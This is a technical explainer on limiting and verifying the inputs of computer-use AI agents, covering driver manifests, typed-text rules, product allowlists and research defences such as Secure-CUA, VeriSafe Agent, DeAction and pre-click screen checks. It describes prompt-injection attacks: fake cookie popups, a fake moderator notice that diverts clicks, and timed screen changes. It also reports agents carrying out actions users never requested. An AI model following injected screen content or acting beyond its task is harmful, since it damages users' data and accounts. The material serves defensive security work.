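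**`terminate: driver_launched`** lets the driver close the program only if the driver started it, so it can't close a copy the user opened. The line has no effect in this manifest because `allow.tools` doesn't include `kill_app`, the tool that closes programs.

**`files`** limits which folders the driver's tools can use. With `recursive: false`, the agent can read files directly inside `forms` but nothing in its subfolders. The driver compares whole folder names, so allowing `forms` doesn't also allow `forms-old`.

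`display: false` blocks screenshots of the whole display and clicks at screen coordinates, since a screen coordinate could belong to any program. The agent can still click at a position within a window, because that request identifies the window and the driver can compare its application with the manifest.

The `files` entry probably doesn't restrict which files the customer database itself can open. If the agent uses the program's Open dialog, the driver receives only clicks and text. Menow describes this gap in Anthropic's product, where an approved application can give Claude access to files outside the folders the user has connected. Marking a connected folder as read-only doesn't reliably prevent changes made through the screen either. The account that runs the application should therefore have no access to files the agent mustn't touch.

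Cua recommends testing a manifest before leaving an agent unattended. A permitted call should succeed without a prompt, the same tool used on another application should return `bounded_resource_outside_manifest`, and an unlisted tool should return `permission_denied`.

OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps* describes a preview for Macs that limits the agent to one window. The user picks the window and chooses whether the agent may read it, operate the controls that it exposes to assistive software, or use the mouse and keyboard in it. Approval lasts for one session of up to 15 minutes, and the agent needs new approval to change the application or the kind of access. In mouse and keyboard mode, the session pauses as soon as the user provides input or switches to another application.

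### Why Cua Driver separates websites from desktop input

A manifest can also restrict an agent to the websites listed under `resources.browser.origins`. The agent may then use only the driver's browser tools, such as `browser_navigate` and `browser_click`. If the manifest also permits general tools such as `click` or `type_text`, the driver will not start.

Suppose the driver accepted a manifest that allowed `type_text` and limited the agent to `https://app.example.com`. A `browser_navigate` call to a different site would fail because the driver can compare the requested address with the list. But `type_text` goes to whatever has focus, which could be the browser's address bar or a page from an unlisted site. The driver can identify the browser as the receiving application, but general input isn't tied to a particular tab, so the driver couldn't enforce the website limit on what the agent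 types.

An agent that needs to control both the browser and the desktop has to use two copies of the driver, one for each. The desktop copy needs a manifest that leaves out the browser and sets `display: false`. Without that manifest, the desktop copy could type into the browser window that the other copy is supposed to protect.

An address rule in a policy file is weaker than a list of origins in a manifest. The policy can restrict the address in a `browser_navigate` call, but it can't stop a permitted page from redirecting to another site after a click.

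### Limits on typed text

A manifest determines where the agent can type, while a policy file can limit what it types. For the phone number, the rule could be:

```yaml
- tool: type_text
  constraints:
    text:
      max_length: 20
      pattern: "^[0-9+ ]*$"
```

The length limit alone does little for security, because the command `rm -r drafts` has only 12 characters and would pass. Cua Driver counts Unicode code points, which don't always correspond to visible characters. For example, "é" can be one or two code points, and an emoji of a family of three is five. A limit set to fit English names exactly may therefore reject some names in other languages.

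The pattern is more useful here because it permits only digits, plus signs and spaces. `^` and `$` tie it to the beginning and end of the text. Without them, every text would pass, because the Rust library behind Cua's patterns searches for a match anywhere in the text by default, and `*` also accepts zero characters.

Line breaks and tabs need particular care. If the executor sends a line break as a press of Return, it can submit a form, send a chat message or run a command in a terminal. A tab often moves focus to the next field, so a single call could fill in the phone number and then the field after it. The pattern in Cua's example policy permits both, along with the ordinary characters on an English keyboard. That is reasonable for an agent writing a document, but not for one that should fill in a form without submitting it.

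Developers who write their own check should test it on text that ends with a line break. In Python, for instance, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so a search with the pattern above would accept a phone number followed by Return. Using `re.fullmatch` avoids this.

For fields with only a few valid entries, the `allowed` constraint is stricter than a pattern. For example, a status field could accept only "active" and "closed". Someone has to update the list whenever the form gains a new status.

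### Reviewing a policy by its effects

A limit on one input type fails if another permitted type has the same effect. Reviewing a policy by effect is therefore safer than reviewing it entry by entry. The reviewer makes a table with a row for each effect that matters and a column for each input type, then marks a cell as closed only if a specific rule prevents that input type from causing that effect. If the reviewer isn't sure, the cell stays open. An effect counts as forbidden only if every cell in its row is closed.

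Suppose the agent should enter the new phone number but leave saving the record to an employee. The policy consists of the manifest and the text rule above.

| Effect | Intended | `click` | `type_text` | `launch_app` | `press_key`, `hotkey` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter text | Permitted | Open | Open | Closed | Closed: not listed |
| Submit the form | Forbidden | **Open** | Closed: no line breaks | Closed | Closed: not listed |
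| Switch application | Forbidden | **Open** | Closed: no tabs or line breaks | Closed: one program listed | Closed: not listed |

Both forbidden rows fail because of `click`. The Save button is in the same window as the phone number field, so a limit by application can't allow clicks on one and block them on the other. If the customer database can hold changes until an employee approves them, that may be the simplest solution, because a click on Save would no longer complete the change. Otherwise, the executor needs a rule about individual buttons, or the operator has to remove `click` and arrange another way to reach the field.

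The last row is a problem because a link in a customer's record may open a browser. In a similar example from Anthropic, Claude clicks a link in an approved email program and the link opens Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening. Cua's manifest would similarly refuse any further click in the browser. The reviewer should therefore split the row into "open another application", which remains possible, and "act in another application", which the manifest prevents. Opening a link can be harmful on its own, for example if the address confirms a payment or contains customer data.

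The table also needs a column for every other tool the agent has, such as a command line. After each change to the policy or the executor, the reviewer can test the closed cells by sending one input for each to a copy of the application that contains no real data.

### Application rules in other products

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also let users limit an agent to certain applications, but their defaults differ from Anthropic's.

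Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks before it uses each application on a Mac. OpenAI's June 2026 documentation also describes an "Always allow" option, which lasts until the user removes the application from a list in the settings, so a permission granted for one task also applies to later ones. Codex can't control terminals or its own window, because that could bypass its security policies. It also can't approve the system's security prompts or authenticate as an administrator. It can click and type in an approved browser, including on sites where the user is logged in, whereas Claude's screen control can only view the browser.

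In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building business agents, an agent can use any website or application until its maker turns on access control and lists the permitted ones. According to Microsoft's preview documentation from April 2026, the list prevents the agent from acting in unlisted websites and applications but not from opening them. If only microsoft.com and the Edge browser are listed, the agent can still open Bing from Edge's search bar, but any attempt to interact with the page fails. To keep the agent from opening unlisted websites and applications at all, Microsoft recommends restricting which ones are permitted on the computer itself, for instance through Edge's policy settings.

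Google added computer use to its Gemini app for Mac on 19 November 2026 (Friedman, 2026, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*). According to TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac*, users can control what Gemini can access, and the app makes a temporary backup of every file it works with. It deletes the backups when the user starts a new task, or after 24 hours. Backups help if the agent damages a document and the user notices in time, but they can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

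Google also offers developers a check on individual actions. Its programming interface can return a safety decision with a proposed action. According to Google, the decision classifies the action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation. This check can treat two clicks in the same application differently, which a limit by application can't do.

### Which button a permitted click will press

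Even the narrowest manifest in this section permits a click on Delete. The driver can confirm that the customer database would receive the click and that the policy permits `click`, but neither check shows which button the agent would click. A developer could add a rule that permits clicks only in the rectangle around Save, but the rule would stop working if the layout changed.

Identifying a control directly is more reliable than giving its position. Cua Driver accepts an `element_token`, a reference to a particular control, and Cua recommends it over pixel coordinates. If the application exposes the control's label, an executor can look it up and refuse a click on "Delete". This check needs additional code because the constraints in Cua's YAML policies compare only the values in the call. Some applications expose no controls to assistive software, so the agent has only coordinates.

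A button's label may still not be enough to judge a click. A button marked "OK" can save a phone number in one dialog and erase a customer's history in the next, so the executor would also need the dialog's text and the user's request. Rules on typed text have the same weakness, because a rule that allows only digits also accepts a wrong phone number.

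## Checking an input against the user's task before sending it

A rule that distinguishes Save from Delete needs information about what an input will do in the application and what the user asked for, and a request to click at 640, 60 contains neither. Calls to named functions are easier to check, but *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one such call can also do more damage than one click.

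A click's meaning gets lost between two steps that a single model often performs at once. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, separate them:

action = Generate(instruction, history, screen)

commands = Ground(action, screen)

An action names an operation and describes its target in words, such as typing a number into the "Phone number" field. Grounding converts the action into machine commands, in this case a click at (640, 60) followed by typing the number. A rule can compare the action, but not the commands alone, with the user's request. Even when the action is correct, grounding can return the position of a different field, so a complete check has to cover both the action and its grounding.

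The checks that researchers have built differ mainly in their source for what an input means. That source can be a planner that never receives the screen's contents, a model that receives only the trusted parts of the screen, the application's developer, or a second model that evaluates each input.

### A plan written before anyone looks at the screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL-NOVA, a system in which a language model plans from the user's instruction without seeing any screenshots. The model writes a complete program in advance, with branches for the situations the agent might encounter, and an interpreter runs it. Whenever the program needs information from the screen, a separate vision model looks at the screen and returns a value, such as a description or a pair of coordinates. CaMeL-NOVA builds on CaMeL, an earlier design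 for agents that call named functions.

Each part of a plan observes, verifies and acts. For the customer form, one part might work like this:

1. The program asks the vision model to summarise the screen.
2. The function `verify_hypothesis` has a model compare the summary with what the planner expected, for example that a customer record is open. The interpreter chooses the next branch according to the result.
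3. The function `find` returns the coordinates of "the Save button below the customer's details", and the program clicks there. If the screen doesn't change, the program can try a fallback.

This design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the planner alone determines which functions can run, in what order and under what conditions. If the customer's comment contains an instruction to export the customer list, the agent can't follow it, because the program has no export step and nothing on the screen can add one. The user can also read and approve the plan before the agent sends any input.

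But a planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for many possibilities. In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents call functions such as `send_email`, plans averaged 4.9 function calls and 3.7 branches. Plans for desktop tasks averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that didn't run. The extra branches are worthwhile, because with the small open model UI-TARS as its vision model, the system solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 when the planner wasn't told to observe and verify first.

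Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, when it gets five attempts at each task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the vision model, the system solved 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) in one. The 109 tasks appear to be those that Claude had solved without the protection, because adding the 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default gives Claude's unprotected score of 37.7% of 369 tasks. Five attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, and in a real customer database, the failed attempts may have changed records too.

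The reported improvement of up to 19% for small models also depends on repeated attempts. The protected system solved 29.0% of the tasks within three attempts, while UI-TARS alone solved 24.4%, apparently in one attempt. Excluding the 30 default successes, a single attempt solved 15.0% of the tasks with the protection and 17.7% without it. The protected system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

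False screen content can still influence which branch the program takes, an attack the researchers call branch steering. Many plans for web tasks start by looking for a cookie popup and clicking a button in it. The researchers put a fake cookie popup inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and landed on a website of the attacker's choice. The planner had written that branch into the program, so control-flow integrity didn't prevent the attack.

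They then tried to detect the fake popup by checking the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured record of the page. This worked for static Google banners, which the DOM labels as advertisements, but not for HTML5 banners, where the attacker can change the label. A second vision model had trouble telling fake popups from real ones without obstructing normal tasks.

An attacker can also change where the click lands without changing which branch the program takes. Choudhary and colleagues gave the same system the task of upvoting a particular forum post. A fake moderator notice on the page claimed that the voting controls had changed and gave new coordinates. The program called `find` to locate the correct upvote button in every run, but in four of five runs `find` returned the position of another post's downvote button, and the agent clicked it.

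### Secure-CUA hides untrusted content from the models that act

The forum attack worked because the vision model had to read the attacker's text while looking for a button. Secure-CUA, developed by Choudhary and colleagues at Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, hides untrusted text like this from both the model that chooses the action and the model that locates its target. On a web page, it treats the application's own labels and buttons as trusted, but not reviews, comments or advertisements.

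Suppose the customer has left the new phone number in the comment field. Secure-CUA would handle the next action in five steps.

1. A browser extension covers the comment and all other untrusted regions with numbered black boxes.
2. A model looks at the covered page and writes a short program that ends in exactly one action.
3. The runtime, which acts as the executor, checks the program and has an interpreter run it. If the program contains a question about a covered region, a separate model sees that region and returns an answer of the specified type, such as a number or a text.
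4. A grounding model receives the operation, the description of the target and the covered screenshot, and returns coordinates. It doesn't receive the text that the agent wants to type.
5. The runtime checks the control at those coordinates and translates the action into browser operations. To type a phone number, it focuses the field, selects the old contents and inserts the new text.

The program for this action could be two lines long:

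```python
number = query(7, "What new phone number does the comment give?", str)
emit(Type("the Phone number field", number))
```

No model reads the comment until the program is complete. The comment can therefore determine what the agent types, but not the field it types into. In a simplified form of the researchers' notation:

action = f(trusted screen, g(untrusted screen))

The program determines both g, what it retrieves from untrusted content, and f, how it uses the result. Grounding must meet a separate requirement, that commands reach the intended control regardless of what the untrusted content shows. Choudhary and colleagues prove by induction that if both requirements hold at every step and all commands pass through the runtime, untrusted content can't influence the run in any other way.

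The runtime can reject an action at several points:

| What the runtime checks | Reasons for rejection |
|---|---|
| The program | It uses forbidden Python features, such as imports, computes its target instead of stating it as fixed text, or ends without an action |
| Answers about covered regions | The answer is missing or has the wrong type, and the program has no fallback |
| The coordinates | The grounding model can't find the target, or the position is outside the visible page |
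| The control at the coordinates | There is no control, a click would leave the application's site, or the agent wants to type into something other than an editable text field |
| Actions on covered regions | The region doesn't belong to the control, or the program hasn't queried it and the runtime hasn't already marked it as protected |

The runtime also rejects an action if it detects that the page has changed in the meantime. After a rejection, it sends nothing to the browser, and the model writes a new program from a fresh view of the page. If an operation fails after starting, the model instead gets a notice that its effect is unconfirmed.

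None of these checks compares the control with its description. If the grounding model returns the position of the Delete button when asked for "the Save button", the runtime finds an ordinary, trusted button there and clicks it. The proof excludes this case by assuming that grounding is accurate. Also checking the control's label could catch this mistake. The runtime also can't verify that the model that read the comment returned the right phone number.

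Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a forum, an online shop, the shop's administration pages and a code repository. They ran each task five times with each of three models, for 6,000 runs. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of them, against 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the system with the advance plan. Secure-CUA plans one step at a time and can adapt to an unexpected page, which probably explains much of its advantage over the system with the advance plan.

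The effect varied widely between models and sites. Gemini 3.8 Flash did 20.4 percentage points better with Secure-CUA on the shop's administration pages, while Claude Opus 5 lost up to 13.4 points on a single site. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unprotected agent, at 426 seconds per task, but used only 10.3% more tokens.

None of the 6,000 runs included an attack, so the case for Secure-CUA's security rests on the proof and its assumptions. The hardest assumption to satisfy in practice is that the labelling rules cover everything an attacker could control. The researchers wrote these rules by hand, with 18 entries for the forum and 123 for the shop's administration pages. If they had missed a field, both the model that chooses actions and the grounding model would have received its contents as trusted. The implementation also works only in web browsers, so a desktop application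 would need another way to identify and cover untrusted regions.

### VeriSafe Agent turns the instruction into conditions

Secure-CUA limits what can influence an action, but it has no built-in check that the action is what the user wanted. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriSafe Agent, a system for phones that does check this. It translates the user's instruction into logical conditions and tests them before an important tap takes effect.

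The application's developer defines what each tap means. For a restaurant app, the developer declares the facts that matter, such as the restaurant's name and the reservation time, and adds code to the buttons to report what a tap would change. The researchers estimate that this takes five to ten lines of code for each group of facts, which they call a state.

When the user gives an instruction, a language model translates it once into rules made from these states. For an instruction to reserve restaurant R before 7 pm today, the main rule is:

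RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = Today, time < 19:00, available = True) → Reserve

The symbol ∧ means "and", and everything to the left of the arrow must be true before the agent may reserve. If the app hasn't yet shown whether a table is available, the condition counts as false. As with a deny-all default, missing information can't permit the reservation.

After that, ordinary code does most of the checking. If a tap would make a condition false, the system first warns the agent, because the new state may be a step toward the right one. For example, an agent buying three apples may have to go through quantities of one and two. If the agent repeats the tap, the system lets it through. For actions that the agent flags as critical, such as tapping Reserve, every condition must hold, even if the agent repeats the tap.

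A rule could require the customer form to show the right customer and the requested phone number before the agent taps Save. This could catch a wrong number that a digits-only pattern would accept.

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent with 300 instructions for 18 apps. Half of the instructions matched a recorded sequence of taps. For the other half, the researchers changed a detail, such as "top-selling books" to "newly released books", so that the same taps were wrong. VeriSafe Agent classified 94.3% to 98.33% of the cases correctly. At 98.33%, it raised four false alarms in the 150 correct cases and missed one of the 150 wrong ones.

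The system's best results depend on a stored list of conditions relevant to the instruction, which a new instruction may not have. The researchers also had no access to the apps' source code, so they annotated the screens by hand. It is therefore uncertain how well the system would work with states declared by many different developers.

VeriSafe Agent's feedback also helped an agent finish its tasks. On 25 difficult instructions, the agent succeeded 10 times on its own, 19 times with the feedback and 23 times when VeriSafe Agent also had the stored conditions. Feedback from a reviewing model, which judged each action instead of applying rules, didn't help the agent complete any of the 15 tasks it had failed. The reviewing model also roughly doubled the cost of running the agent because it ran at every step, while VeriSafe Agent's cost stayed almost constant as tasks got longer.

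Translating the user's instruction into rules is the weakest part of the process. The system checks the rules for syntax and type errors, translates them back into English and has another model compare the result with the original instruction. Even so, the model sometimes made things up when an app had very many states, and translating the same instruction twice could produce different rules. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs raised accuracy on 50 difficult cases to 96% without the stored conditions and 100% with them. A single wrong condition could block a task completely, although this didn't happen in the researchers' test.

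VeriSafe Agent treats two texts as equal if the similarity of their language-model embeddings is at least 0.7, so that "Jan 01" matches "January 1st". Two phone numbers that differ by one digit may well pass such a test, so identifiers and account numbers need an exact comparison.

A larger weakness is that the agent decides which of its actions are critical. If it taps Reserve without flagging the action, it gets only a warning and can tap again. The rules also cover only the goals in the user's instruction. If the agent followed an injected prompt to export contacts, no rule would cover exporting, and the system would apparently let the tap through. An allowlist or scope rule would still be needed to block it.

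### A second model that judges each action

Most applications have neither labelled regions nor declared states. A second model can still look at the screen and judge whether a proposed click makes sense. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built a judge of this kind, DeAction. They count an action as aligned if it meets three conditions:

- It serves the user's instruction and not someone else's.
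- It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
- It can reasonably be seen as a contribution to the task, even if it is inefficient or fails.

DeAction starts with a quick check that approves obvious steps, such as opening the email app when the task is to send an email. If this check doesn't approve an action, DeAction analyses it in more detail. It looks for injected instructions on the screen, works out what the action means, predicts the result and compares that result with the user's goal. If DeAction rejects the action, it sends the agent the reasons, and the agent can propose a different one. The tests allowed up to three such retries.

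The researchers measured DeAction's accuracy on MisActBench, their collection of 2,264 human-labelled actions. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the judge, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were misaligned. It was better at catching actions that followed injected instructions than at catching the agent's own mistakes. InferAct, an earlier judge, caught 96.0% of the misaligned actions when running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more than half of its flags were false alarms.

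A larger share of DeAction's flags would probably be false in normal use than on MisActBench, where about 44% of the actions are misaligned. The results imply that DeAction wrongly flags about 7% of the aligned actions. If only one action in 100 were misaligned and the error rates stayed the same, DeAction would flag about eight misaligned actions and 68 harmless ones in every 1,000. An executor that stopped the task at every flag would be hard to use. Asking for a revision is more practical because a false alarm may then only delay the task.

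In live tests with GPT-5.1 Instant as the judge, DeAction greatly reduced the success of prompt injections without doing much harm to ordinary tasks:

| Agent | Successful attacks, without → with DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% → 6.0% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42.0% → 4.0% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32.0% → 2.0% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

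On average, the judge took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in each step. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, so an attacker who wrote instructions specifically to deceive DeAction might succeed more often. Ning and colleagues found that well-disguised instructions had already deceived both the quick check and the detailed analysis. The model also misidentified what was at given coordinates, and sometimes interpreted a task's requirements too narrowly.

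### Choosing between fixed rules and a judge

Fixed rules are more predictable than a judging model because the same rule, action and application state always produce the same answer. A developer can also test them before the agent starts. But someone must first define what the rules refer to, by labelling a web page or declaring an app's states. Even then, VeriSafe Agent uses a model to translate the user's instruction, and Secure-CUA uses one to find the button. If that model makes a mistake, the rules can permit the wrong tap even when they are applied correctly.

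A judge needs no preparation for each application and can take context into account, such as a dialog showing that an "OK" button will erase a customer's history. But it reads the same screen as the agent, so false text there can mislead both. Even a judge that stops 94% of attacks lets some through if an attacker can keep trying.

For most agents, it makes sense to apply the allowlist and scope rules first and let a judge review only what they permit. The judge should be able to refuse an action but never to override a rule, so that deceiving it can't give the agent more permissions. If the judge returns no verdict, the executor should refuse the input. The executor can skip the judge for screenshots and waiting, which saves time. For payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, it is worth writing a fixed rule that checks the actual control and the values in the form.

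## Checking that the screen has not changed before the input is sent

A click can satisfy the allowlist, the scope rules and a judge and still press the wrong button. These checks rely on a screenshot that may be several seconds old when the executor sends the click, because the model needs time to interpret the screenshot and choose an action. If the screen changes before then, the click goes to whatever is now at those coordinates.

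Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. The delay between the screenshot and the input averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, though ten tasks are too few for a precise average. Delays on phones are similar. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, timed five Android agents and found averages between 4.18 and 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task.

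Suppose the agent has typed the new phone number into the customer form and wants to save it, just as the computer offers to install an update:

| Seconds since the screenshot | On the screen | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The form, with Save at 1250, 909 | The executor captures the form and sends the screenshot to the model |
| 3.0 | An update dialog opens, and its "Restart now" button covers Save | The model is still working from the picture of the form |
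| 6.4 | The dialog is still open | The model requests a click on Save |
| 6.5 | The computer restarts and the new number is lost | The executor clicks at 1250, 909 and returns "OK" |

The model chose the right button and the executor followed all its rules.

Some safety measures lengthen the delay. A judge such as DeAction adds several seconds to each step, and a person who has to approve a payment may take minutes. Qian and colleagues point out that forced pauses for reasoning also leave more time for the screen to change. The check for changes should therefore come last, after the judge and any human approval.

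### The assumption of an unchanged screen

Qian and colleagues use the term visual atomicity for the assumption that the screen is the same at both moments:

S(time of the screenshot) = S(time of the input)

Here, S is the state of the interface. Ordinary events can break the assumption. In one of the researchers' examples, a phone call arrives while the agent is preparing to send a message, and the agent's tap on the Send button answers the call instead. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an advertisement on the Forbes homepage that loads late and covers part of the article link. They also tested agents with the rotating promotions on the eBay and Amazon homepages, where a click on one offer could open the next.

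Someone can also deliberately change the screen after the model receives it and before the input is sent. Xu demonstrated this on a Linux desktop. Qian and colleagues did so on Android, where all six agents they tested carried out actions that the user hadn't requested. Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't prevent this attack, because the model's decision is correct for the screen it was given. Warning the model doesn't seem to help either. Jiang and colleagues added a reminder about page updates to an agent's instructions and measured no improvement.

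Just before sending an input, the executor can run a precondition check to test whether the screen still matches the state on which the agent based that input.

### Three comparisons before each click

In April 2026, Xu published a check of this kind called Pre-execution UI State Verification. It is a 180-line Python module that wraps the executor's click-sending function. Before each click, it takes a new screenshot and compares it with the one the model received. It makes three comparisons, or layers, and cancels the click if any of them finds a suspicious difference.

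The first layer compares the pixels around the target. It cuts a square of 160 by 160 pixels, centred on the click, out of both screenshots, converts the squares to greyscale and calculates their structural similarity (SSIM):

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2σ₁₂ + b) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(σ₁² + σ₂² + b))

μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two images, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, which measure contrast, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which measures whether light and dark areas are in the same places. The small constants a and b prevent division by zero. Programs usually calculate SSIM for many small windows within the image and average the results.

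Identical images score 1. If a square only gets slightly brighter, say from an average of 200 to 210 on a scale of 0 to 255, the score stays at about 0.999. If a different window covers the square, the light and dark areas no longer match and the score drops sharply. The module cancels the click if the score is below 0.92. Xu chose this threshold after harmless changes, such as cursor movement, scored above 0.97.

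An average can hide a small but important difference. Suppose a button's label takes up 5% of the square and changes from "Save" to "Delete". Even if the similarity is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, the average is 0.95 and the click goes ahead. A changed digit in a price would be even harder to detect.

The second layer compares the screen outside the area around the target, so it can't detect the changed label either. It counts the pixels whose grey value has changed by more than 20 on the 0-to-255 scale and cancels the click if they make up more than 0.2% of the total. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is about 4,100 pixels, or a square with sides of 64 pixels.

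The third layer compares the lists of open windows at the two moments. It cancels the click if a new window has a title containing "security", "alert", "warning", "zenity" (a Linux program that displays dialogs) or "systemoverlay". It misses dialogs with other titles, such as "Software Updater" or "Warnung" (German for "warning"), and it doesn't react when an existing window comes to the front.

In the customer form example, the update dialog covers Save, so the first layer would probably cancel the click. The model would then get a new screenshot showing the dialog and could close it.

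### How well the comparisons worked

Xu tested the module in 180 trials in which something visible changed before the click. It cancelled the click in every trial and added less than 0.1 seconds of delay. Xu also ran the same scenarios without the module, to find out how many clicks would go astray:

| What appeared | Clicks cancelled with the module | Layer responsible | Clicks diverted without the module |
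|---|---|---|---|
| A banner in the corner | 45 of 45 | Rest of the screen | 0 of 45 |
| A dialog in the centre | 45 of 45 | Rest of the screen | 0 of 45 |
| A full-screen window | 45 of 45 | Target in 30, rest of the screen in 15 | 30 of 45 |
| A window over the target | 45 of 45 | Target | 45 of 45 |

The list of windows made no difference in any of the trials because one of the other layers had always cancelled the click already.

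The module may be less useful than its 100% interception rate suggests. The banner covered nothing the agent needed, and without the module, no click landed on it. Cancelling those 45 clicks was arguably unnecessary, and a new email notification would also cause the module to cancel clicks.

Xu reports no false alarms in 30 separate trials without interference. Even if those trials were typical, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. They were probably not typical, because the screens had no video, rotating advertisement or busy chat window, and less than 0.04% of the pixels outside the target area changed in any trial. In another experiment, an ordinary browser animation changed 0.4% of the screen, twice the threshold, and the module cancelled the click. False alarms could therefore be common on busy screens.

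The evidence also comes from a single researcher, who designed the interference, the defence and the tests. The paper is a preprint, and its 180 trials covered only six tasks, three of them variations on the same checkout form, on one Ubuntu system. Xu set the threshold for the target area using some of the same kinds of interference as in the trials, and reports a margin of at least 0.28 between that threshold and the highest score under attack. But some of the later attacks scored as high as 0.89, which leaves a margin of only 0.03. The results are good evidence that the module catches large, visible changes on a quiet desktop, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in an office.

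The module let through 44 of 45 clicks in further trials where Xu changed what a click on a web page would do without changing how the page looked. It cancelled the other click because of the browser animation. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, since the two screenshots are identical. Xu suggests adding a layer that compares the structure of the page.

### Watching a web page for changes

Jiang and colleagues at Ohio State University built such a check for browsers. It starts recording changes when the agent observes the page and continues while the model plans. It records elements that appear, disappear or change size, changes to text, and changes to attributes such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. It ignores cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour. If it has recorded any changes by the time the agent is ready to act, the executor cancels the action and alerts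 the user.

The researchers tested the check on nine pages they had made and five real websites, running each case ten times. Without it, the agent made a mistake in all 14 cases, for example by buying a ticket after the price had risen above the user's limit. With the check, it made none. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

However, the test counted only wrong actions, so a check that cancelled everything would have scored perfectly too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a refreshed advertisement, can cause unnecessary interruptions, but they don't report how often this happens. The check also can't detect a desktop dialog that covers the browser, so an agent that uses both the browser and other programs would also need a screen check.

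### Checking the control instead of the picture

Comparing whole screens or pages causes false alarms because most changes don't affect the agent's next input. The executor can instead check whether the click would still reach the same control.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten agents. The three that referred to page elements directly, instead of clicking at coordinates, passed all five tests in which the layout changed, and the other seven failed all five. A reference to a button still leads to that button if it moves, and if the button disappears, the action usually fails instead of affecting something else.

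Browser-testing tools have worked this way for years, because a test that clicks too early gives unreliable results. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, a page in the documentation of Microsoft's testing tool, a click goes ahead only when five conditions hold:

- The description of the target matches exactly one element.
- The element is visible, meaning that it has a size above zero and the page's style doesn't hide it.
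- It is stable, meaning that its position and size have stayed the same for at least two consecutive animation frames.
- It receives events, meaning that a click at that point would hit this element and not something on top of it.
- It is enabled.

Playwright waits until all five conditions are true before clicking, and reports an error if that takes too long. A subscription prompt on top of the button prevents the click, but an advertisement moving elsewhere on the page does not.

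These checks have limits. Two frames last about a thirtieth of a second on a typical screen, so a carousel that turns every few seconds counts as stable between turns. Developers can also skip some of the checks with the `force` option. Playwright makes none of them before a key press, so an executor that sends keystrokes must itself check that the intended window and field still have focus.

The executor also has to decide what counts as the same control. In one of Playwright's examples, a website checks the user name and then replaces a disabled "Sign Up" button with an enabled one, and Playwright correctly clicks the new button. But an "OK" button in a new dialog may also match the agent's description of the "OK" button in an earlier dialog. A safer check would compare the window and the dialog's text as well as the button's label.

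Outside the browser, an executor can look up the control in the accessibility tree, the structured list of controls, labels and values that an application exposes to assistive software. It would record which control is at the chosen coordinates when it captures the screenshot, then check that it is still there before clicking. For applications that don't expose their controls, comparing pixels may be the only option.

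Even a reliable reference doesn't help if the control stays the same but the information around it changes. All ten agents failed every test of this kind. In one, the user wanted a ticket for at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was planning, but the Buy button didn't change. To prevent this purchase, the executor would have to read the price again and compare it with the limit immediately before clicking.

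### Dealing with a cancelled input

After cancelling an input, the executor has to send the model a new screenshot, which starts another delay of several seconds. If the screen changes harmlessly during half of these delays, a strict check doubles the average number of attempts per click. On a page with a constantly moving advertisement, the agent may never click. The executor should therefore ask the user for help after a set number of failed attempts.

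A time limit on the task makes this harder. Jiang and colleagues included a login with a one-time password that expired while the model was planning. Cancelling the input prevents the agent from submitting an expired code, but if every new attempt takes just as long, the agent never logs in.

Several actions in one response cause a different problem. If the agent selects the old phone number, types the new one and clicks Save, the first two inputs change the screen. The check could then block the click on Save because the screen no longer matches the original screenshot. The executor could capture a new reference image after each input, but that image would include any dialog that had opened in the meantime, even though the model had not seen it. Requesting one action at a time is safer on screens where unexpected changes are likely.

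### Why the check can't close the gap completely

A precondition check takes time, and the screen can change after the check and before the click. Jiang and colleagues measured a remaining gap of about 0.13 seconds. If relevant changes occur at random, at an average of λ per second, the probability of at least one in a gap of t seconds is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

With one such change per minute, the probability that a change falls within the gap is about 10% for a gap of 6.51 seconds and 0.2% for 0.13 seconds. Deliberate changes aren't random, so Jiang and colleagues also tried to time changes to fall within the remaining gap. They succeeded twice in 1,000 attempts with one method and three times in 1,000 with another.

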